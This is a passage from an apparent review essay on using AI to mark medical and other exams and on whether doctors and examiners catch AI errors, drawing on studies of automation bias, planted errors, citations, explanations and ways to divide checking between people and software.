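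| | Chosen features | Neural network trained on marked answers | Fine-tuned language model | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully trace how it reached a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| It relies on relevant features | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
| The same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
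| Its builders control the training data | Fully | Fully | Only the marked answers | No |
| It may learn bias from human marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may learn bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The general language model ranks worst on most rows, but it appeals most to schools and exam boards because it doesn't need hundreds of marked answers to each question. English exam boards rarely reuse questions, so they seldom have such answers before the exam. Williamson cites research in which essay-marking software built for one question still tended to do better than general software.

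The table may slightly understate the general model's exposure to human bias. Users often add a few marked examples to the instructions, as Williamson notes elsewhere, and those examples could reintroduce the examiners' preferences. But a school can read and replace a handful of examples, which is much easier than finding bias in thousands of training scripts.

Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. The evidence has to be specific to each qualification, including its candidates, the abilities it measures and the types of question it uses. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* says the same about assessments without AI. For example, evidence that an exam can identify students ready to pass a children's medicine placement would not justify using it to license children's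 doctors. Collecting new evidence each time is expensive, so AI marking will probably become practical first in exams that set similar tasks for similar students every year, as many medical school exams do.

Williamson also argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, which the paper treats as a "cognitive activity about the cognition of others". This is a view about what judgement is, not how well models mark, so a model could lack judgement in this sense and still give marks closer to the senior examiner's than most human markers do. Much of the research the paper cites on language models' weaknesses also tested systems much less capable than those of late 2026.

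### Tests on medical students' work

Studies in medical education suggest that models are better at checking whether a student did something than at judging how well the student did it. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* (Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of notes that 168 first-year medical students wrote after interviewing actors. The actors and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, checked the notes against 85 items. ChatGPT was wrong 1% of the time and the actors 7.2%. A current model should have little trouble with a clear checklist if an old one could do this. But Kubota and colleagues warn that automated scoring can overvalue whatever is easy to detect and undervalue less tangible parts of professional judgement.

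*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of marking. At a Beijing teaching hospital, 92 fourth-year students each spent up to 15 minutes interviewing a virtual patient aloud. Each interview was scored by one of ten teachers, who did not see the score from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Half of the 100 points were for gathering information, with about 40 checklist items, and half were for communication.

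The median score was 93 from the model and 94 from the teachers, but they agreed only moderately about individual students. The intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.54 for information, 0.29 for communication and 0.51 for the total score. The average gap between the two total scores was 3.1 points, but nearly all the students did well, and by a rough calculation a marker who gave everyone 94 would have come about as close to the teachers' scores.

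The teachers were partly responsible for the disagreement. They had only a brief orientation, and differences in their severity accounted for 37% of the otherwise unexplained variation in total scores and 52% in communication scores. Since only one teacher scored each student, we can't tell from the study whether two teachers would have agreed any better with each other. The narrow range of scores also lowers the correlation, which rises from 0.51 to about 0.72 after a statistical correction.

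Gao and colleagues report that the model was relatively generous to weaker students, but their figures seem to show the opposite. The model's scores ranged from 77 to 100, and the teachers' from 84 to 99. The teacher's score minus the model's shrank as scores rose, which suggests that the model marked weaker students more harshly than the teachers did. This discrepancy should be resolved before anyone uses such scores to decide who passes, because weaker students are most at risk of failing. The researchers recommend the model for practice but not for independent high-stakes decisions.

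A model's scores can be very consistent and still differ from those of experts. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, tested four models on 122 summary statements, in which students condense a patient's story into a line or two that points towards a diagnosis. Each model scored every statement five times under each of four sets of instructions, and the researchers compared these scores with ones two experts had agreed on.

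Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores every time. With the best instructions, which included three marked examples and the reasons for their marks, it matched the experts on 71% of scores. Mistral Large's scores varied slightly more, but it matched the experts on 77%. GPT-4o matched them on 67%, and a small model that a school could run on its own computer matched them on 60%. All the models did better on yes-or-no criteria, such as factual accuracy, than on three-level ones, such as how well the student had narrowed down the possible diagnoses.

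While preparing the instructions, Stadler and colleagues noticed that Claude and the small model sometimes confused the description of the patient with the student's statement. Clearer formatting addressed the problem. A school that checked only whether the scores were repeatable might never notice that the model was marking the wrong text.

*Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) found that AI graders were more consistent with one another than surgeons were. Six AI systems answered three cases based on the US oral exam for general surgeons, and the same six systems and three senior surgeons graded the answers from 0 to 3. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a group of graders scores, was 0.70 for the AI systems and −0.92 for the surgeons. A negative value means that when one surgeon's scores went up, the others' tended to go down.

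This striking result isn't evidence about marking trainees, because none took part. The three surgeons had no training in the scoring and were too few to represent human examiners, and AI graders may agree because they share the same preferences. No grader gave any answer a 0, the score for dangerous advice, so the study can't show whether an AI grader would fail a candidate whose plan could kill the patient, which is an examiner's most important judgement.

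These studies mostly concern scoring. For extrapolation, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores*, followed 473 second-year students at a Chinese medical school. The students practised taking histories from virtual patients, and a language model scored their practice. Each student later took an exam in which they interviewed an actor for 20 minutes. The examiner could not see the practice scores.

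Students who got higher practice scores from the AI tended to do better in the exam, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The correlation was almost as high (0.37) among students whose exam patient had back or flank pain, which none of the practice cases covered, so rehearsing the same complaint can't explain the whole link. Two earlier exam results predicted about 14% of the variation in exam scores, and adding the AI's practice scores raised this to about 24%.

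A link of this size could help teachers decide whom to offer extra help, but it is far too weak to predict an individual student's result. More able or conscientious students may also do well in both settings, regardless of how the AI marks them. But one interview with one examiner is an imprecise measure, so the correlation might have been higher if each student had seen several patients. Some of the researchers developed or ran the practice system, so a test at another school would be valuable.

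### Months of supervisors' comments

Much of a trainee doctor's assessment takes place at work, where supervisors watch her with patients over several months and write short comments. A committee reads these comments to decide whether she can progress to the next stage of training. No single comment decides the result, and no mark scheme lists the right answers. A committee with dozens of trainees may have thousands of comments to read, which makes it tempting to have a language model summarise them.

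Researchers applied language software to such comments before chatbots became common. *Using Natural Language Processing to Automatically Assess Feedback Quality* (Ötleş, Kendrick and colleagues, 2021) describes software trained to judge how useful supervisors' feedback was to surgical trainees. *Exploring how feedback reflects entrustment decisions using artificial intelligence* (Gin, ten Cate and colleagues, 2022) examines how the wording of feedback related to entrustment, the decision about how much supervision a trainee needs. The first use is less risky because it assesses the supervisor's comment, not the trainee.

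Supervisors' comments and ratings may be biased before any software reads them. *Differences in Narrative Language in Evaluations of Medical Students by Gender and Under-represented Minority Status* (Rojek, Khanna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 87,922 evaluations from two US medical schools and found that supervisors' choice of words differed with students' gender and ethnicity. Many of the words that differed described personality, not competence. *Comparison of Male vs Female Resident Milestone Evaluations* (Dayal, O'Connor and colleagues, 2017) found that ratings of men training in emergency medicine rose about 13% faster than ratings of women. Neither study can fully separate bias from real differences in performance. But if the comments are biased, a model that summarises them accurately will pass the bias on to the committee.

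To test whether the model adds its own bias, a school can change the names and pronouns in a set of comments and compare the summaries. This won't detect bias already in the comments. For that, the school would need independent evidence of how the trainees performed, for example from examiners who watched recordings of them with patients.

Summaries can also leave out the comments that matter most. Suppose 58 of 60 comments about a trainee praise her, and the other two describe nights when she failed to call for help with a deteriorating patient. A summary that omits those two would cover 97% of the comments, but its readers would miss the best reason to delay her progress.

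Kane's four steps apply here too, although the evidence is harder to collect. For scoring, the comments have to describe accurately what supervisors saw. For generalisation, they have to come from enough supervisors and cover enough kinds of work, including nights and emergencies. If nobody watched a trainee at night, a model can't fill that gap, and a fluent summary may make it less obvious. For extrapolation, the judgement has to match how the trainee will work with less supervision. For the decision, the consequences have to justify holding the trainee back or letting her progress.

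The purpose of the assessment determines which of these steps needs most attention. *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework* describes a programme that gives practising doctors feedback and identifies those who need further education or reassessment. The programme did not involve AI. Its developers collected separate evidence that doctors found the feedback useful and that the follow-up decisions were sound. An AI summary would also need separate evidence for each use, because trainees' approval of the summaries as feedback would not show that a committee could safely base its decisions on them.

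A useful trial would give one committee the full comments and another the AI summaries for the same trainees, then compare their decisions. It would need to include enough struggling trainees, because committees will usually agree about the others whatever they read. Where the decisions differed, experienced supervisors could check the original comments to see whether the summary had left out something important or had helped its committee notice a pattern the other missed.

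## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Hospitals and medical schools usually guard against AI errors by asking a professional to review the outputs. Reviewers catch some errors, but in two studies whose figures allow a count, doctors ended with the right answer in only about a fifth to a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. Hardly anyone has tested examiners, so we don't know whether they do better or worse.

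### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Its clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they often followed wrong suggestions.

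Reviewers can miss errors for several reasons. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people monitor a machine less closely when it is very reliable. They also tend to rely too much on automation when they are busy or short of time. Hospitals often buy AI to save time, which discourages careful review. A doctor may also check an output less carefully when it agrees with what she already suspected, and a plausible diagnosis can stop her from thinking of others.

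People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If so, doctors should be better at catching penicillin prescribed to an allergic patient than a subtly wrong diagnosis. The fluent prose of language models may make errors even harder to catch, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

The remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. More time will help a doctor who is rushed, but it won't do much for one who no longer expects to find errors.

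### Two measures of reliance

A reviewer's final accuracy doesn't show whether she catches errors, because an excellent tool raises the accuracy of anybody who copies it. Researchers therefore record her answer before and after she sees the AI's. Chanda and colleagues, who tested 46 dermatology doctors, used two measures from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the AI's answer.
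- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her own answer.

A doctor who always copies the AI scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. A doctor who decides by coin toss scores about 50% on each. The two scores add up to about 100% for anyone whose choice to follow the AI doesn't depend on whether it is right. The dermatology doctors scored 64.3% for AI reliance (110 of 171 cases) and 64.6% for self-reliance (31 of 48). These add up to 129%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, perhaps partly because they felt surer of their own answer when it was right.

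The effect of these habits on accuracy depends on the tool. The doctors had 171 chances to gain from this tool's advice and only 48 to lose, so they did much better with it. If a worse tool had reversed those numbers, the same habits would have led them to correct about 31 answers and spoil about 61.

Self-reliance also overstates how well reviewers catch errors, because it leaves out cases where the doctor's initial answer was also wrong. The study's counts imply that the tool was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of those, the doctor was also wrong at first and never found the right answer. The final answer was therefore right in only 31 of the 92 cases, or 34%. The checking rule should use this lower figure for d. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, checking then breaks even when the doctor overturns about 1% of correct outputs, rather than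 2%.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that such measures often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't. For example, a doctor might reject the suggested drug but notice, while reading the recommendation, that she had forgotten to look at the kidney results. Neither measure would count this as a benefit. This is a good reason not to judge a whole product by these two measures, but they suit the narrower question of whether reviewers catch errors.

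### Planted errors

Good tools make few errors, so researchers often plant some to test whether reviewers catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2026 NEJM AI trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

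Physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

That average includes three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the scores on those three didn't differ, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The training didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but they had all taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

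People may not notice when AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so students' sense of having learned something from it did not indicate that their answers had improved.

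Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the drop in scores resembles the known effect of any wrong information. This is a fair objection to the term "automation bias", which implies that people are especially inclined to believe machines. To show that, the trial would have needed another group that got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Physicians might well have followed a respected colleague's wrong diagnosis just as often.

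The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference may not all be harm from the errors. Some of it may have arisen because physicians given good advice could copy correct answers they would not have found alone.

The objection matters less to a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the tool's errors, because doctors missed many of them, whatever the psychological reason. But it does affect the choice of remedy. If people accept wrong information from any source, warning doctors about AI in particular may do little good, and making claims easier to check may do more.

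Rodman and Zwaan also want researchers to ask whether a doctor and an AI together do better than human reasoning alone, according to HealthManagement.org's summary, *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*. By that standard, a tool that causes some new errors is still worth having if it prevents more. Qazi and colleagues' trial can't show whether AI meets this standard, because the researchers chose the error rate, and a tool that made serious errors in half of all cases would never be used on patients.

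### Warning lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

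Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, because ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same figure for every case and doctors can't use it to identify which recommendation to doubt.

If so, the trial largely tests whether models can spot errors in another model's advice, and planted errors may be too easy to spot. ChatGPT didn't make these mistakes itself, so there was no particular reason to expect other models to share them. A model's own mistakes may come from a misleading case or from a common misconception repeated in its training data. Other models could then make the same mistake and give it a green light, leaving the doctor more confident in a wrong answer than she would have been with no light at all.

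### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Another common suggestion is that doctors should give their own answer before they see the AI's, so that it can't influence their first thoughts. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work on up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered without the AI, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI could then describe where the two analyses agreed and differed, and criticise each diagnosis.

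Physicians averaged 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for their answers before any help from AI. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 in favour of it going first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

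This result probably depends on how good the tool is, though it looks like evidence against making doctors answer first. The AI alone scored 87% on average, well above the unaided physicians. With a tool that good, any arrangement that makes doctors follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show which order helps doctors catch errors.

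The trial also showed that a physician's diagnoses can influence an AI's second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and only 3% of the time when it hadn't. The AI had explicit instructions to disregard them. A doctor who finds her diagnosis on the AI's list will naturally feel reassured, but the AI may have included it because she suggested it. Software could prevent this by completing its analysis before it receives her diagnoses.

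Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's second opinion then improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases, but still made them worse in 8%.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many clinical tools now cite sources so that doctors can check the answers. An August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues from the German Cancer Research Center tested how doctors use these sources. The tool, CORA, answered questions about skin disease and displayed passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

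| | Doctor thought a citation supported the AI | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, 34.8% of doctors kept their own correct answer, compared with 92% otherwise. The first figure is imprecise because it is based on only 23 cases (95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%), but even the top of that range is far below 92%.

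A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug but lack the fact that makes the answer correct. If an answer recommends the standard dose of levofloxacin for the man with pneumonia and poor kidneys, a guideline that recommends levofloxacin for pneumonia supports only the choice of drug, though it appears to support the dose as well. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

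Still, it was reasonable for the doctors to trust answers with supportive citations. Among decisions where either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both, the AI was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when the doctor saw support, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when the doctor didn't. Switching to the AI's answer whenever the doctor saw support would have corrected 121 answers and spoiled 23. But errors with convincing citations would get past this rule, and rereading the citations in the same way won't reveal them.

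The study also does not prove that the citations caused the doctors to give up correct answers. The doctors rated each passage after seeing the AI's answer, so those whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the passage more generously. They may also have been less sure of themselves in those cases. To test whether the citations had this effect, researchers would have to randomly give right and wrong answers a supportive citation, an irrelevant one or none, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

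### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

A tool can also explain its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked each to diagnose 20 cases. One group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

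Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains for those who saw only a diagnosis (5.0 points) or a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were small enough to be chance. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list followed it at least 63% of the time, compared with about 30% for those with the step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what is missing from it.

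This is less encouraging for explanations than it first appears, because the step-by-step version was also more accurate. It gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the bare answer and 13 for the top diagnosis on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. That comparison may be too strict, because it also removes cases where the AI's help made a difference. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per version, and the versions were not all wrong on the same cases.

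The radiologists also don't seem to have treated errors in the reasoning as a warning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. That did no harm in those cases, but it suggests that the presence of an explanation mattered more than its content.

Other experiments on explanations also had mixed results. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. They also describe a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. But Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions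 when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The radiologists became more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Explanations can therefore help reviewers catch errors, but a maker can't assume that its own explanations will.

### Must a tool be explainable?

Some writers go further and argue that doctors shouldn't use a tool if nobody can explain its answers. Others think it is enough to show that the tool is reliable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

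London makes the best argument for requiring only reliability, which is that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed lithium for decades because it helped patients, though nobody could explain how. Careful testing has often been a better guide than theories about why a treatment works. If an unexplained tool misses fewer cancers than an explainable one, choosing the explainable one means more patients will die. Rudin disputes that this choice arises so often, because models that people can understand can be just as accurate.

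The best argument for explanations is that they can help a doctor resolve a disagreement with the tool. Suppose the doctor wants to give doxycycline and the tool recommends levofloxacin. If a colleague had recommended it, she could ask why and might discover that he hadn't seen the kidney results. With only the tool's accuracy rate, she can't tell whether this recommendation is wrong or reflects something she overlooked.

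Defenders of this view add that comparing software with drugs makes software look more reliable than it is. A drug that works in one hospital usually works in the next, but software can fail when its surroundings change slightly. They cite a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

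Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can guard against such failures without an explanation of each output. If the maker is open about how it built and tested the tool, she can see whether the test included patients like hers. A wrong answer can also come with a sensible-sounding explanation, as the experiments above confirm. Blackman and Veerapen are much less comfortable with unexplained tools that act without a clinician.

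Researchers also disagree about whether the explanations are genuine. Much explanation software works backwards from a model's inputs and outputs, and only approximates what the model did. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. In one study, explanation software produced reassuring explanations for models that had never been trained.

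Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, answer that doctors already rely on human experts, whose explanations are imperfect in the same way. An explanation can be useful, they argue, if it helps a doctor to predict how the tool will behave when the facts change, or to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. (This is the same Hatherley who holds that AI can never be trustworthy.)

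As with the duty to give reasons, a doctor reviewing a recommendation most needs to be able to check the claims in its explanation. That is a good reason to make tools show the facts and sources behind a recommendation, as the law sometimes requires, but not to reject a well-tested tool because nobody can trace its calculations. Doctors in these experiments missed most of the errors even with citations in front of them, so explanations can't replace evidence that errors are rare.

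### Why AI errors did little harm in lung pathology

A large trial seems to contradict the worrying results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases from tissue slides, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer from the AI on a case they had diagnosed correctly without it in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%).

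It would be natural to conclude that pathologists are better than dermatologists at resisting bad advice. The counts suggest otherwise:

| | Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| AI was wrong and the doctor was right without it | 48 of 736 (6.5%) | 34 of 5,264 (0.6%) |
| Doctor stayed right in those cases | 31 of 48 (65%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |
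| Correct answers lost to an AI error | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Final answer right in all cases where the AI was wrong | 31 of 92 (34%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |

Both groups stuck to a correct answer about 65% of the time. Harm was ten times rarer in lung pathology because the pathologists had about a tenth as many chances to be misled by the AI. The close match is partly luck, since 34 and 48 are small numbers, and the pathologists might sometimes have changed their minds over four weeks without any AI. But these figures are not evidence that the pathologists were better at reviewing. Error rates also help explain why the trials with planted errors look so alarming. Qazi and colleagues, for example, put errors in half of the cases that one group saw.

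The pathologists were also poorly placed to catch the AI's errors because the same slides tend to be hard for people and software. Working without AI, they were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in 86 of the 120 (72%) where the AI was wrong. A reviewer is therefore least likely to know the answer when the tool needs correcting. This also explains why the pathologists lost only 12 correct diagnoses even though they adopted the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those 120 readings.

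Pathologists in this trial rejected good advice far more often than they were misled by bad advice. In 324 readings, the AI was right, but the pathologist had been wrong without it and was still wrong with it. That is 27 times the number of readings in which an AI error turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Clinicians in NOHARM and Kenya also ignored much of the good advice they got.

The low rate of harm will last only as long as the tool stays accurate. In a separate test on consecutive patients, the same model wrongly predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. The trial with the eight pathologists didn't include this task. If it had, the same reviewing habits would probably have led to many more harmful changes.

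Nearly all this evidence comes from prepared cases. In a clinic, a doctor can talk to the patient and order another test, which might make her less dependent on the AI's opinion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that looked for signs of copying. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help and did little better than chance, so physicians don't seem to have adopted its assessments wholesale. But this doesn't show that they caught its errors, and the notes would also look alike if physicians had paid the chatbot little attention.

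### Examiners who see the AI's mark first

There is little evidence about examiners. Most studies of AI marking compare marks that a person and a model gave separately, so they can't show whether seeing the model's mark would have changed the person's. For example, *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares an instructor's marks with a GPT model's on 70 handwritten exams, each with six essay questions. It explores how the two might work together to mark more fairly, but it measures their consistency without testing how one influences the other.

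Some designs nevertheless depend on human review. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten university exams. The agent's total scores correlated at 0.97 with the human marker's and differed by about two-thirds of a mark on average. To protect students close to a grade boundary, a person reviews every grade before it becomes official. This works only if a reviewer who has just seen a mark of 12 would notice that the answer deserves 13.

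There are reasons to doubt that reviewers catch the errors. Placing a mammogram on a scale of suspicion is a little like marking, and even very experienced radiologists often accepted a wrong category when it was suggested to them. Similarly, an examiner who would have given 13 herself may find a suggested 12 reasonable. However, she has the student's whole answer to read, and an experienced examiner may have a firmer sense of the standard than a doctor has of an unfamiliar disease.

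A school could test fairly cheaply whether seeing an AI's mark influences examiners. For each of a set of answers, it could randomly assign examiners to see a supposed AI mark of either 10 or 14. If the two groups' own marks then averaged 11.6 and 12.8, the four-mark difference in what they were shown would have shifted their marks by 1.2, or 30% of that difference. A third group, shown no AI mark, would show what examiners give on their own. Until somebody runs such a test, a school that shows examiners the AI's mark first shouldn't treat their agreement with it as independent confirmation.

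## How can the checking be divided between tools and people?

A doctor or an examiner can approve the AI's answer after seeing it, or judge the case herself before seeing that answer. Alternatively, the software can check her judgment, or handle the easy cases and leave her the rest. These arrangements let different errors through and take very different amounts of human time.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer's guidelines for automated scoring describe five ways to organise marking. People do all the marking in one, and software does all of it in another. In the other three, a person and the software both mark every answer. The exam board can use the software's mark only as a check, sending the answer to a second person if the two marks are far apart. It can also average or add the two marks, or include the person's mark in the formula that produces the final score. Williamson's paper for Ofqual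 adds arrangements in which people see only some of the answers. These save the most work but raise the hardest questions about fairness.

### A person reviews every output

A person who sees the AI's answer before deciding will catch obvious conflicts, such as one with a recorded allergy, but may miss plausible errors because it has already influenced her own answer. Williamson warns of this anchoring effect and of uncritical review, and sees no gain in efficiency for an exam board. A doctor's review can be much quicker.

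An exam board might still review everything for a year or two. Williamson points out that the board would learn a great deal about where the software goes wrong. Disagreements between the reviewer and the software should go to a second marker, so that the reviewer doesn't simply overrule the software or give in to it.

### The person and the AI judge separately

Here the AI and the examiner mark each answer without seeing the other's mark, and a third party settles any disagreement. This catches errors that only one of them makes, including plausible ones, because the AI's mark can't anchor the examiner. It misses errors they share. It also takes more work than any other arrangement, since one person has to mark every answer and another has to settle the disputes. Williamson adds that this third party must be confident in weighing a colleague's mark against a machine's. The board should also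 track which candidates' answers cause disputes, in case the software often misjudges the phrasing of one group.

Averaging the two marks is cheaper than bringing in a third marker, but it only halves an error in one of them. If the examiner correctly gives 14 and the software incorrectly gives 8, the student gets 11 and fails an exam with a pass mark of 13.

Breast screening offers some evidence for having tools and people judge separately. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The study also tested AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could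 not see the AI's result, and images with a high AI risk score went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had been concerned.

### The software checks the person

The person can also decide first and let the software look for mistakes. An exam board can have software mark every answer in the background and send large discrepancies to a second examiner, or use them to spot an examiner who needs retraining. The tool in the Kenyan clinics similarly checked what the clinical officer had typed. This arrangement is good at catching slips, such as a penicillin prescribed to an allergic patient at the end of a long shift. It misses errors the software can't detect, and it doesn't help when people ignore a valid warning, as the Kenyan officers often did.

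This arrangement adds little work, because the person works as usual and spends extra time only on the alerts. It also fits Ofqual's rules, since a person still sets the mark. Williamson reports that Ofqual particularly supports research into using AI for quality assurance.

The software should show its output only after the person has decided. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI did not flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included many AI errors by design, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead a reader as much as a wrong one.

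### The software handles routine cases

The AI can also decide the cases where it has high confidence and pass the rest to a person, which can greatly reduce the number of cases people have to check. But nobody checks the cases the AI decides, so its confident errors get through. This approach therefore depends on how well the AI identifies the cases that are difficult for it, which is again the problem of abstention.

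Software can avoid part of this problem by finding new answers that match one a person has already marked and giving them the same mark. Williamson describes this as very successful for questions where the marks depend on specific concepts. If 600 students write "order an ECG" in slightly different words, an examiner needs to judge the point only once. This method would be much less useful for a page of clinical reasoning, because hardly any two pages match.

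Dividing candidates between people and software can be unfair even if both mark well. Suppose examiners are on average one mark more generous than the software, and two students write equally good pages on chest pain. The software flags one page as unusual and passes it to an examiner, who gives it 13. The other gets 12 from the software and fails. Williamson argues that the two students have in practice faced slightly different criteria, unless the question has an objective answer. Ofqual's rules require the same criteria for everyone, whoever the assessor is.

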